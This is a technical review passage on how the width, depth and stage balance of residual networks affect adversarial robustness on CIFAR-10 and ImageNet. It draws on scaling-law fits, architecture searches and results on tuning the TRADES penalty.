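| 40 | 51.89% | 52.18% | 53.19% | 59.47% | 60.44% | 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% | 52.74% | 53.24% | 59.40% | 60.56% | 61.14% |

WRN-46-20 has about seven times as many parameters as WRN-28-10. The gains between these two corners of the grid are:

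| Gain from WRN-28-10 to WRN-46-20 | Without extra data | With extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, in points | 2.37 | 1.15 |
| Robust accuracy, in points | 2.44 | 2.73 |
| Share of clean errors removed | 15.6% | 12.7% |
| Share of errors under attack removed | 5.0% | 6.6% |

Measured in percentage points, the larger network gains as much robust accuracy as clean accuracy without extra data, and more than twice as much with it. Measured as the share of the small network's errors removed, the clean gain is about three times the robust gain without extra data and about twice with it. The two measures give different results because the small network makes far fewer errors on clean images than under attack. With extra data, it mislabels 9.07% of clean images, so a gain of 1.15 points removes an eighth of those errors. The robust gain is more than twice as large but removes a fifteenth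 of the errors under attack, because the small network mislabels 41.59% of attacked images.

Both measures are valid. Percentage points show how many more test images the larger network gets right, which is what a user would notice. The share of error removed shows how much of the smaller network's error the larger one eliminates, and by that measure, enlarging the network does little against adversarial attacks.

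The two accuracies are also linked, because an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network also classifies the unaltered version correctly. Without extra data, 59.9% of the images that WRN-28-10 classified correctly stayed correct under attack, compared with 61.0% for WRN-46-20. If the images that only the larger network classified correctly had stayed correct at the smaller network's rate, they would account for 1.42 points of the 2.44-point gain in robust accuracy. With extra data, the rate rose from 64.2% to 66.4%, and these images would account for only 0.74 points of the 2.73-point gain. Both estimates are probably too high, because images that only the larger network gets right are likely to be difficult and easy for an attack to flip. So with extra data, most of the gain in robust accuracy came from better resistance on images that the smaller network could already classify.

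Averaging over the rest of the grid separates width from depth:

| Change | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width from 10 to 20, average of four depths | +1.13 | +1.31 | +0.57 | +1.78 |
| Depth from 28 to 46, average of three widths | +0.43 | +1.21 | +0.43 | +0.99 |

Doubling the width and adding depth both raised robust accuracy by more points than clean accuracy. For depth, the robust gain was more than twice the clean gain in both data settings. The rows do not compare equal increases in size, since doubling the width quadruples the parameters and the added depth multiplies them by only 1.75.

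Chance affects clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. If the other networks vary between runs as much as WRN-28-10 did without extra data (1.20 points clean and 0.23 robust), the averaged differences are uncertain by about 0.9 points for clean accuracy and 0.2 for robust accuracy. The clean gains without extra data would then be difficult or impossible to distinguish from chance. With extra data, the spread in clean accuracy between runs falls to 0.25 points, and both clean gains are at least twice their uncertainty.

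Many differences between individual results are no larger than noise. WRN-28-15 and WRN-28-20 are practically tied in both settings, and so are WRN-40-20 and WRN-46-20. WRN-34-15 scored 0.06 points below WRN-34-10 without extra data but 1.09 above it with extra data. Without extra data, the clean accuracies of all networks except the baseline lie within 1.34 points of one another, so they provide almost no evidence of which larger network is best on clean images.

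### Larger networks on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues enlarged their SiLU ResNet-50 in several ways and kept the training and test attacks the same. The original network had 69.7% clean and 42.3% robust accuracy. The last row of the table is for EfficientNet, a separate family of networks in which depth, width and image resolution increase together.

| Change | Clean gain in points | Robust gain in points | Clean errors removed | Errors under attack removed |
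|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as deep (ResNet-101) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 11% | 6% |
| Three times as deep (ResNet-152) | 4.2 | 3.7 | 14% | 6% |
| Twice as wide | 1.5 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.3% |
| Four times as wide | 3.9 | 2.8 | 13% | 5% |
| Image resolution from 224 to 380 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 6% | 3% |
| Three times as deep, four times as wide, resolution 380 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 28% | 15% |
| EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 42% | 31% |

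Changing depth or width alone never raised robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Scaling everything up together raised robust accuracy slightly more than clean accuracy in ResNet and considerably more in EfficientNet.

The result for the network that was twice as wide is weaker evidence against widening than it seems. Xie and colleagues widened ResNet-50 by switching to ResNeXt, which splits its middle convolutions into 32 groups to save weights. A block in the first stage has about 70,000 weights in both the original network and the one twice as wide, so the wider network is hardly any larger. The network that was four times as wide has a little over twice as many weights per block.

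Increasing network size improved robust accuracy more with ReLU than with SiLU, though the ReLU networks started lower. Tripling the depth raised ReLU's robust accuracy from 33.0% to 39.4%, a gain of 6.4 points compared with 3.7 for SiLU. The deeper ReLU network still fell short of the 42.3% that the ordinary ResNet-50 reached with SiLU, which required no extra computation. Xie and colleagues did not report clean accuracies for the enlarged ReLU networks, so these results can't show whether robust or clean accuracy gained more.

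Their largest network, EfficientNet-L1, also lost less clean accuracy from adversarial training than ResNet-50 did. ResNet-50 fell 7.1 points, from 76.8% to 69.7%, while EfficientNet-L1 fell only 1.9, from 84.1% to 82.2%. EfficientNet-L1 was also trained for longer and with more regularisation, so size may not explain the whole difference. But both Mądry and colleagues and Xie and Yuille also found that adversarially trained networks gained more clean accuracy from size than ordinary ones did.

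### A scaling law for robustness

More recent work has asked how large a network should be for a given amount of training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of wide residual network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. All of them used SiLU, TRADES and weight averaging. They then fitted a formula to the test loss:

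L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the dataset grows, and E stays constant. The loss is the TRADES loss on test images attacked with PGD-40.

B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. An FID of zero means a perfect match, and their best generator reached 1.65. The fit was

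A = 6.69, α = 0.24, β = 0.23

B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

Worse images therefore raise the loss that no amount of scale can remove. They also make B smaller, so enlarging the dataset helps less.

The researchers fitted a straight line to convert loss, L, into robust accuracy: accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L. For a network of 36.5 million parameters, the size of WRN-28-10, the size term in the loss is about 0.102. Making the network seven times as large would lower that term to 0.064 and add about 2.9 points of robust accuracy. Another sevenfold increase, to 1.8 billion parameters, would add only 1.8 points.

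Gowal and colleagues' grid offers a rough check of the formula, because its largest network is also about seven times the size of its smallest. The measured gains were 2.44 and 2.73 points in the two data settings. The close match to the formula's prediction must be partly luck, since the two groups used different data, losses and activation functions. The formula also implies that the benefit of size does not depend on the amount of data, because N and D appear in separate terms. The similar gains in the two data settings are consistent with that.

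### Balancing network size and data

Training compute grows with both N and D. For these networks, Bartoldson and colleagues found

FLOPs ≈ 7,822 · N · D

where FLOPs covers the whole of training. The constant for ordinary training of language models is about 6. Most of the difference comes from convolution, because a wide residual network applies its average weight at about 146 positions in the image. Each use takes a multiplication and an addition. Adversarial training then costs 27 forward passes per image, compared with 3 in ordinary training: 20 for the ten attack steps, 1 for the clean prediction and 6 for the TRADES loss and its gradient. Multiplying 146 by 2 and by 27 gives about 7,900.

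For a fixed budget, a larger network means fewer images. Substituting D = FLOPs / (7,822 · N) into the loss and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best balance:

α · A / N^α = β · B / D^β

Since α and β are almost equal, the size term and the data term should also be almost equal. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ FLOPs^0.48 and D ∝ FLOPs^0.52

With ten times the compute, the best network therefore has about three times the parameters and trains on 3.3 times the images. This is close to the balance that earlier work found for language models. When the images are poor, the balance shifts towards larger networks because additional data helps less. Fitting the results in a different way also shifts the balance somewhat towards size, with exponents of 0.56 for parameters and 0.43 for images when the generated images are good.

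According to every version of the fit, the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the larger network. A larger network can thus be less robust than a smaller one if it uses compute that could have gone to training on more data. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss.

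*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that a tenfold increase in model size cut the success rate of attacks by about 13.4% on average, while a tenfold increase in data cut it by about 3.2%. However, the paper compares existing models that also differ in training objective, architecture and how carefully their data was prepared, so these averages do not predict the effect of enlarging a single adversarially trained network.

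The scaling law can't show whether clean or robust accuracy gains more, because the TRADES loss combines the two. The trained networks are a better guide. From the WRN-82-8 to the best model, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters trained on 500 million samples, clean accuracy rose from 93.11% to 93.68% and robust accuracy from 71.59% to 73.71%. The robust gain was nearly four times as large in percentage points, but the relative reductions in error were almost the same, at 8.3% for clean error and 7.5% for robust error. More data contributed to both gains, so neither is due to size alone.

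### The predicted ceiling

With unlimited parameters and perfect images, only E = 0.48 remains, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90% on the straight line. With images from the best generator, E rises to 0.56 and the maximum robust accuracy drops to about 84%.

These limits are long extrapolations. Nobody has trained on generated images with an FID of zero, and the line used to convert loss to accuracy was fitted to networks well below the ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted another formula, with E = 0.52 for perfect images, which would put the limit nearer 87%. The existence of a ceiling is more believable than its exact height. They estimate that even reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, several hundred million times the compute used for their best model.

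The researchers also looked for a reason accuracy might level off below 100%. Three of them tried to classify the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the best network. Their accuracy averaged about 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some had become ambiguous, and others looked like a different class to people as well as to the network.

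A perturbation of 8/255 can change what a small image appears to show, and when it does, we should not expect a network of any size to recover the original label. Leaving out these invalid images raised the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The match at 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because three colleagues are a small sample and the attack had aimed its perturbations at one network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations made against robust networks fooled people more easily than those made against ordinary ones. Attacks on a more robust network might therefore produce more invalid images, and the human score would fall as the network improved.

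## With a fixed budget, should a robust network be wide or deep?

For a given number of arithmetic operations, an adversarially trained network should probably be deeper and narrower than the usual wide residual network, with a smaller last stage. Three groups, two using CIFAR-10 and one using ImageNet, reached roughly this conclusion by training many networks. But they measured the budget differently, and a design with fewer parameters can take twice as much computation to run.

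### Parameters, FLOPs and training time

When all stages have the same number of blocks N and the same width k, parameters and FLOPs are both roughly proportional to N · k², so it hardly matters which one the budget fixes. WRN-46-15 has N · k² = 7 × 225 = 1,575 and WRN-28-20 has 4 × 400 = 1,600. Gowal and colleagues found that the two networks take about the same time to train, around five hours on their hardware. The deeper network was 0.96 points more robust without extra data and 0.66 points more robust with it.

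The budgets come apart once the stages differ. If stage i has Dᵢ blocks and width factor Wᵢ, then

parameters ≈ 4,608 · (D₁W₁² + 4D₂W₂² + 16D₃W₃²)

FLOPs ∝ D₁W₁² + D₂W₂² + D₃W₃²

Moving capacity towards the input therefore reduces the number of parameters but not FLOPs, so using the freed parameters to add blocks or channels there makes the network slower.

Training time depends mostly on FLOPs, so doubling the FLOPs per image halves the number of images a network can train on with the same compute. Two networks with equal FLOPs may still take different amounts of time to train, because layers run one after another and a deep, narrow network can leave part of a processor idle. Few papers match all these budgets. *GRAPE* (2026), which enlarges a network during adversarial training, matches FLOPs at inference and reports parameters separately, but inference FLOPs don't include the compute used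 for training.

### Shrinking the last stage

Hanxun Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied each stage separately in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*. A different group, with Shihua Huang as first author, ran the activation function tests with two recipes.

Hanxun Huang and colleagues started from WRN-34-10, which has five blocks in each stage. They tried one, three, five, seven and nine blocks per stage, trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training, and tested them with PGD-20. The standard network ranked 45th for robustness. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than those with over 80 million, and robust accuracy varied by around six points among networks with about 20 million.

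Hanxun Huang and colleagues list the five most robust networks. The FLOPs column follows from the number of blocks.

| Blocks per stage | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs relative to 5-5-5 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-7-1 | 22.2 | 1.13 | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| 9-9-1 | 25.9 | 1.27 | 86.90% | 53.65% |
| 7-9-3 | 39.7 | 1.27 | 86.91% | 53.16% |
| 7-7-1 | 21.3 | 1.00 | 87.01% | 52.97% |
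| 7-5-1 | 17.6 | 0.87 | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| 5-5-5 (standard) | 46.2 | 1.00 | 87.06% | 51.43% |

All five have only one or three blocks in the last stage. Extra computation cannot explain the whole gain, because the 7-7-1 network uses as much computation as the standard one and the 7-5-1 network uses less. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages alone lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage alone raised it.

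Width behaved in much the same way. Narrowing the first or second stage did harm, but narrowing the last one helped:

| Width factors | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10 (standard) | 46.2 | 87.13% | 52.04% |
| 10-10-8 | 33.8 | 87.17% | 52.62% |
| 10-10-6 | 24.1 | 86.80% | 53.57% |
| 10-10-4 | 17.1 | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| 10-10-2 | 12.7 | 86.79% | 53.95% |

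The 10-10-4 network gained 2.24 points with 63% fewer parameters and, by the formula above, 28% fewer FLOPs.

Shrinking the last stage helps only up to a point. Removing it left the network two points less robust than WRN-34-10. Cutting it to one block and width 2 gave a robust accuracy of about 52%, no better than WRN-34-10, though with 70% fewer parameters. The researchers then tried all 25 combinations of their five best depth settings and five best width settings, and none beat 10-10-4 alone.

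Small differences in these tables mean little. The standard network is listed at 51.43% in one and 52.04% in the other, and the 10-10-4 network is listed elsewhere in the paper at 54.99%. If results for the same design can vary by 0.6 or 0.7 points, the order of the top five is uncertain, and the best of the 125 networks probably ranked first partly by luck. The overall pattern is more reliable because it is based on many networks.

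### WRN-34-R and its hidden cost

Hanxun Huang and colleagues doubled the widths of the 10-10-4 network to 20-20-8 and called the result WRN-34-R. This quadrupled the parameters to 68 million but raised robust accuracy by only 0.36 points. They compared it with WRN-34-12, a standard network of about the same size, under several training methods, including MART, whose loss gives special treatment to misclassified images.

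| Dataset and training | Change in clean accuracy, in points | Change in robust accuracy (AutoAttack), in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training | +0.65 | +0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | +1.43 | +1.63 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | +1.07 | +1.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 500,000 extra images | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD adversarial training | +0.69 | +0.78 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | +0.28 | +0.38 |
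| CIFAR-100, MART | +0.98 | +1.71 |

WRN-34-R did better in every comparison, but under PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 its advantage was 2.26 points when measured with PGD-20 and only 0.85 with AutoAttack. The searches over depth and width also used PGD adversarial training and PGD-20, so they may overstate the gains too.

The two networks also match only in parameters. The sum in the parameter formula is 15,120 for both, but the sum for FLOPs is 2,160 for WRN-34-12 and 4,320 for WRN-34-R. Shihua Huang and colleagues list 9.6 billion and 19.1 billion FLOPs. Their tests include a fairer opponent, the standard WRN-46-14, with 18.6 billion FLOPs and nearly twice as many parameters as WRN-34-R. They trained all three networks with TRADES and averaged three runs:

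| Network | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.6 | 84.93% | 51.97% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 85.22% | 52.63% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 | 19.1 | 85.80% | 53.23% |

Enlarging the standard design gave 0.66 of the 1.26 points. The better arrangement of stages added the other 0.60 at equal FLOPs, a modest gain but several times the spread between runs.

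### How deep for a given number of FLOPs?

Hanxun Huang and colleagues had failed to find a rule for changing depth and width together. Shihua Huang and colleagues tried again with a larger search, measuring the budget in FLOPs. They trained 343 networks with between 2 and 11 blocks in each stage, then 512 networks with width factors between 4 and 20. Total depth and width were only weakly related to robust accuracy. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that larger networks are more robust, because those experiments mostly enlarged all stages together, while many networks in the new search had their extra capacity in the last stage.

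The most robust networks for a given budget had about as many blocks in the second stage as in the first, and fewer in the third. Their average ratios were 2:2:1 for depth and 2:2.5:1 for the width factors. The width factors multiply a base number of channels that doubles at each stage, so the actual channels are in the ratio 32:80:64, and the last stage has twice as many as the first.

To choose between depth and width overall, Shihua Huang and colleagues defined the depth share

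r = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃) / (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + W₁ + W₂ + W₃)

Depth's share is the total number of blocks divided by the sum of all blocks and all stage width factors. It is 12/42 = 0.29 for WRN-28-10, which has four blocks and a width factor of 10 in each of its three stages, and 33/81 = 0.41 for WRN-70-16. When this share was varied from 0.3 to almost 0.95 with FLOPs fixed, robust accuracy rose steadily up to about 0.7 and then dropped quickly.

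Their smallest network under this rule, WRN-A1, has 14-14-7 blocks and width factors of 5-7-3, giving 35/50 = 0.70. It needs about as many FLOPs as WRN-28-10 but has about half the parameters. In their tests it was about as robust as WRN-34-R with roughly a quarter of the FLOPs, and more robust than WRN-70-16 with an eighth. The result against WRN-70-16 is less surprising given that, in the same basic recipe, WRN-70-16 beat WRN-28-10 by only 1.14 points under AutoAttack.

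The figure of 0.7 depends on an arbitrary unit, because the share adds the number of blocks to a width measured in multiples of a base number of channels. If the base were 32 channels instead of 16, WRN-A1's width factors would halve and its share would become 0.82. The rule is more useful for deciding how to enlarge a network. Keeping the share constant means increasing depth and width in proportion, so a network with eight times the FLOPs is twice as deep and twice as wide. The largest network in the family has 68 blocks and a total width factor of 30, about double the smallest network's 35 and 15.

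### Why too much depth hurts

Shihua Huang and colleagues give no cause for the fall beyond 0.7. One candidate is a shortage of width. FLOPs grow with the square of the width but only in proportion to depth, so at a fixed budget a network with four times as many blocks must have half as many channels. The table applies their stage ratios to the budget of WRN-28-10:

| Depth share | Total blocks | Channels in the three stages |
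|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 157, 393, 314 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 118, 296, 237 |
| 0.7 | 36 | 89, 223, 179 |
| 0.9 | 88 | 57, 142, 114 |

Raising the share from 0.7 to 0.9 more than doubles the number of blocks and removes over a third of the channels. *Step by Step Network* (2025) argues that residual networks in ordinary training can become too narrow when depth is added at the expense of width. It cites proofs that a network below a certain width cannot approximate every function, however deep it is. Those proofs concern a minimum width and do not predict a peak at any particular share, so they support the general argument about width more than a specific value for the share.

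The other possible explanation is that very deep networks are harder to train. Peng and colleagues found that adversarial training became unstable in their deepest and narrowest networks. But Xie and Yuille trained networks of up to 638 layers on ImageNet without narrowing them, and robust accuracy was still rising at the greatest depth. A share of 0.9 corresponds to only about 180 layers here, so depth alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, and the loss of width is the better guess. However, the basic recipe makes only 100 passes through the training set, and a deep, narrow network might need more. Training the networks at 0.7 and 0.9 for 400 passes would show whether the gap closes.

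### A range instead of a ratio

Peng and colleagues objected that a rule for three stages doesn't say what to do with the four-stage networks common on ImageNet. They proposed a width-to-depth ratio, which is the average of Wᵢ/Dᵢ over all stages except the last. Here Wᵢ is the actual number of channels in the 3 × 3 convolutions. ResNet-50 has 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages, with 64, 128 and 256 channels, so its ratio is

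(64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6) / 3 = 32

One study randomly sampled networks with three to six stages, each about the size of ResNet-50, and trained them on ImageNet with a fast adversarial training recipe. Clean and robust accuracy both tended to rise as the ratio of width to depth fell, until the ratio came close to zero. At every attack strength, the best tenth of the networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5.

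Rebuilding ResNet-50 with 5-8-13-1 blocks and 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels gave it a width-to-depth ratio of 9.0 and kept the number of parameters almost exactly the same. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 30.59% to 33.87%, averaged over three training runs with a spread of 0.15 points or less. This is the cleanest evidence that the balance of depth and width matters on ImageNet.

Hanxun Huang and colleagues had made a simpler change to the same network, using a similar fast training recipe. They cut the last stage to 40% of its width, then widened the whole network to restore the parameter count. Their baseline was almost the same, at 30.48%, but the change improved it by only 0.66 points. On ImageNet, shrinking the last stage therefore seems to matter less than making the rest of the network deeper and narrower.

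Both measures can be computed for the CIFAR-10 networks as well:

| Network | Blocks per stage | Width factors | Depth share | Width-to-depth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4-4-4 | 10-10-10 | 0.29 | 60 |
| WRN-34-12 | 5-5-5 | 12-12-12 | 0.29 | 58 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11-11-11 | 16-16-16 | 0.41 | 35 |
| WRN-34-R | 5-5-5 | 20-20-8 | 0.24 | 96 |
| WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 5-7-3 | 0.70 | 11 |
| WRN-28-10 as rebuilt by Peng and colleagues | 14-16-3 | 8-8-8 | 0.58 | 13 |

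WRN-A1 falls inside the range that Peng and colleagues found, even though the two groups used different datasets, training recipes and budgets. That agreement is better evidence than either rule alone. By both rules, the standard wide residual networks are much too wide.

WRN-34-R is more robust than WRN-34-12, even though it is worse balanced by both measures. It has twice the FLOPs and a small last stage, neither of which the ratios capture well. The width-to-depth ratio leaves out the last stage entirely, so the 10-10-10 and 10-10-4 versions of WRN-34-10 have the same ratio. A designer needs to consider the balance between stages separately.

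Peng and colleagues used parameters as the budget, and their version of WRN-28-10 has about 1.8 times the FLOPs of the original by the formula above. They also added SiLU and made other changes to their CIFAR-10 networks, so those results don't isolate the effect of depth and width.

### Why AdvRush found no relation

In an architecture search, a program chooses the network's design. *AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) searched for networks whose loss changes smoothly as the image changes. The paper compared twelve networks and found no clear relationship between robustness and either width or depth, which seems to contradict all the findings above.

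However, they compared widths and depths inside a single cell, a small graph of operations that their program designs and the network repeats many times. Depth ranged only from 2 to 4, and width from 2.5 to 4 times a base value. They did not compare total numbers of cells and channels, which the other groups varied.

The cells also differed in their operations, which mattered far more. Two of the networks have the same cell widths and depths but scored 66.01 and 59.53 on a measure that combines clean and robust accuracy. The more robust one had 4.2 million parameters and used mostly convolutions, while the other had 2.3 million and relied more on pooling and skip connections, which have no parameters. Because other causes produced differences this large, a comparison of twelve networks could not have detected a moderate effect of width or depth. Mok and colleagues concluded only that width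 and depth "may have less influence over robustness".

*Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses WRN-34-R and the networks of Shihua Huang and colleagues, all designed with hand-made rules, as baselines for its own search.

### Do the rules hold with other recipes and more data?

Both CIFAR-10 searches used about the same basic training recipe. This is a weakness because Shihua Huang and colleagues' work on activation functions showed that a longer recipe can reverse a ranking. They trained their finished networks with the longer recipe, but those networks also had a new kind of block, so the evidence for the peak at 0.7 comes only from the basic recipe.

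Extra data seems to shrink the benefit. When Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 images, the advantage of WRN-46-15 over WRN-28-20 fell from 0.96 to 0.66 points. With extra images, WRN-34-R beat WRN-34-12 by 0.60 points, a smaller lead than it had under any of the three methods without them. Robust overfitting may be part of the reason. Cutting the last stage removes many parameters, which could help mainly when training images are scarce. With the extra images, WRN-34-12 hardly overfitted, ending training within 0.1 points of its best AutoAttack score.

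There is very little evidence at the largest scale. Peng and colleagues applied all their changes at once to WRN-70-16 and gained 1.31 points with one million generated images, but only 0.38 with 50 million. Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-82-8, which has a depth share of 0.62, beat a WRN-70-16 trained with the same compute. This fits the rule, but WRN-82-8 also processed more images during training, which may fully explain the result. Their best network, WRN-94-16, has equal stages and a depth share of 0.48. Training a 2:2:1 network on the same data would be worthwhile, but there seems to be no published attempt.

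### The effect on clean accuracy

A better arrangement of depth and width rarely costs clean accuracy. The table collects the comparisons in which the budget stayed the same or fell:

| Change | Fixed budget | Clean accuracy, in points | Robust accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, blocks from 5-5-5 to 7-7-1 | FLOPs | −0.05 | +1.54 |
| WRN-34-10, last width factor from 10 to 4 | none, both lower | −0.10 | +2.24 |
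| WRN-28-20 to WRN-46-15 | all three | −0.14 | +0.96 |
| The same, with extra data | all three | +0.15 | +0.66 |
| WRN-46-14 to WRN-34-R | FLOPs | +0.58 | +0.60 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, narrower last stage | parameters | +1.18 | +0.66 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ratio from 32 to 9 | parameters | +1.80 | +3.28 |

In the first four rows, the changes in clean accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance. The gain in robustness comes from images that the network could already classify correctly. Narrowing the last stage of WRN-34-10, for example, raised the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack from 59.7% to 62.4%.

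On ImageNet, the same kind of change improves the network more generally. Peng and colleagues' rebuilt ResNet-50 classified more clean images correctly, and its accuracy under attack rose by 3.28 points. If the newly correct images had stayed correct under attack at the old rate, they would account for about one of those points.

Clean accuracy drops when the whole network shrinks. Hanxun Huang and colleagues reduced every stage of the 10-10-4 network to a quarter of its width, leaving about one million parameters. Robust accuracy fell by 4.09 points and clean accuracy by 6.39.

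## Why might width and depth affect robustness differently?

No theory yet explains why adversarially trained networks do better when they are deeper and narrower than the usual wide residual network. The most useful experimental evidence is about width alone, and it suggests that wider networks need a stronger penalty for predictions that change under attack. The mathematical work is mostly about the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. This work connects size with robustness, but only under assumptions that adversarially trained networks rarely meet.

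### Correct predictions and stable predictions

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) separately measures the two requirements for robust accuracy, that a prediction is correct and that it does not change under attack. It uses clean accuracy for the first and introduces perturbation stability for the second. Perturbation stability is the share of test images whose predicted class stays the same under attack, whether or not that class is correct.

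They trained WRN-34 networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, three times each, and tested them with PGD-20. With the penalty weight β at its usual value of 6, the results were:

| Width | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |

Wider networks had higher clean accuracy but were less stable. Between widths 5 and 10, the loss of stability slightly outweighed the gain in clean accuracy, and robust accuracy fell by 0.27 points. That drop is smaller than the spread between runs at width 10 (0.39 points), and it depends on the attack. Under FAB, Square Attack and C&W (an attack on the margin between class scores), the width-10 network had higher robust accuracy than the width-5 one, by 0.55 to 0.88 points.

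Stability also counts wrong predictions that the attack doesn't change, so its fall is less worrying than it looks. PGD pushes an image away from its correct label, so it is less likely to change a prediction that is already wrong, and a network that makes more mistakes looks more stable. Subtracting robust accuracy from stability gives the share of images that a network misclassified and whose predicted class stayed the same under attack. This share fell from 21.52% at width 1 to 13.07% at width 10, a drop four times as large as the fall in stability. Among images that the network classified correctly, the share that remained correct under attack rose slightly, from 62.7% to 63.8%.

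Under PGD adversarial training, the share of correct predictions that survived attack did fall, from 62.1% at width 1 to 58.5% at width 10. But widening doesn't always lower this share. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, which also used PGD adversarial training, widening WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 raised it from 59.2% to 60.6%, and from 64.0% to 66.1% with extra data.

### A stronger penalty for wider networks

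If wider networks lose stability at a fixed penalty, the obvious remedy is to raise the penalty. Wu and colleagues tried six values of β from 6 to 21 at each width:

| Width | Best β | Robust accuracy at β = 6 | Robust accuracy at best β | Change in clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 47.81% | 48.01% | −2.48 |
| 5 | 12 | 54.45% | 55.61% | −2.85 |
| 10 | 18 | 54.18% | 56.43% | −2.69 |

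Wider networks did best with a larger penalty β, and they gained more from using their best value. When each network used its best β, the width-10 network scored 0.82 points higher than the width-5 network.

The other results in this experiment suggest that width does not itself cause instability. At β = 21, the width-5 network had 79.25% clean accuracy and 74.15% stability, both higher than the width-1 network's 76.26% and 69.33% at β = 6. A wider network can achieve a better trade-off between the two, but at the same β it has higher clean accuracy and lower stability. Researchers who tune β on a small network and then reuse it on a large one will therefore underrate the large one.

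Tuning the penalty weight β separately for every large network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues automated it with a method called Width Adjusted Regularization. The method first tunes β on a very narrow network and records the ratio of clean loss to robustness penalty at the end of training. While a wider network trains, the method keeps adjusting β to hold that ratio. For WRN-34-10, it arrived at a β of 16.43 and a robust accuracy of 56.46%, practically the same as manual tuning, in 50 GPU-hours instead of 192.

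The benefit of a larger β is probably smaller than the PGD-20 results suggest. Raising β from 6 to 18 on WRN-34-10 improved robust accuracy by 1.38 points under FAB, but by only 0.55 under C&W and 0.40 under Square Attack. Under AutoAttack, the automatically tuned network reached 54.73%, against 53.08% for the TRADES network on the leaderboard. Wu and colleagues also changed the learning-rate schedule to reduce overfitting, so the stronger penalty may not account for all of this 1.65-point difference.

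Wu and colleagues found a larger effect with PGD adversarial training, after rewriting its loss as clean loss plus λ times the increase in loss under attack. The usual method has λ = 1. At λ = 2, the robust accuracy of WRN-34-10 rose from 50.12% to 55.78%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. This result is surprising and worth testing with AutoAttack. When λ exceeds 1, the clean loss has a negative weight, so they had to adapt the training method.

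The CIFAR-10 searches that favoured deep, narrow networks trained every candidate with the same recipe. If the wider candidates needed a stronger penalty, this put them at some disadvantage and could partly explain the preference for a depth share near 0.7. Nobody seems to have repeated a search with the penalty tuned for each design. Deeper networks may need a stronger penalty too, but Wu and colleagues didn't vary depth.

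### From width to steeper gradients

Wu and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason for the drop in stability. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between those inputs. With a local Lipschitz constant, this bound applies only near one image. If the loss has a local constant K, a perturbation of size ε can raise it by at most Kε, so a small K keeps the robustness penalty small.

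For a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m units each, they proved that the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is at most of order

√(m · H)

Making the network ten times as wide therefore allows gradients about 3.2 times as steep. They also recorded the steepest gradient over the ten attack steps during TRADES training, and it was generally steeper in wider networks.

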